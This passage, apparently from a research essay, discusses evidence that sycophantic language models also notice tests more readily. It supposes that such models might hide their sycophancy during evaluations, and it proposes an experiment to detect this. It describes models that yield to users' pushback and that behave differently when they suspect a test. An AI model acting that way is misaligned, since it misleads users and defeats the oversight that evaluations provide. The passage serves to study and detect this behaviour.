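*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examines the link in the opposite direction, from sycophancy to test awareness. Training models to be more sycophantic made them better at noticing signs of a test. In gpt-oss-20B, strengthening internal features related to sycophancy also increased evaluation awareness. If this holds for commercial models, the most sycophantic ones could be the best at recognising a sycophancy test, and like model K they might then behave better in it than with users. But the researchers measured awareness, and it is still unknown whether these models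 hide their sycophancy during tests.

Researchers could test this by replaying real conversations in which a user pushes back on a correct answer. A model would reply to each conversation in its original form and again with the same objection rewritten as a benchmark item. If the model yields more often in the original form, researchers could ask it afterwards which versions it took for tests, which would help show whether it yielded less often in the rewritten form because it recognized a test. A third version, with an explicit note that the conversation is a test, would show how much knowing this can change how often the model yields. Running the experiment on several models would also show whether their ranking changes between versions.
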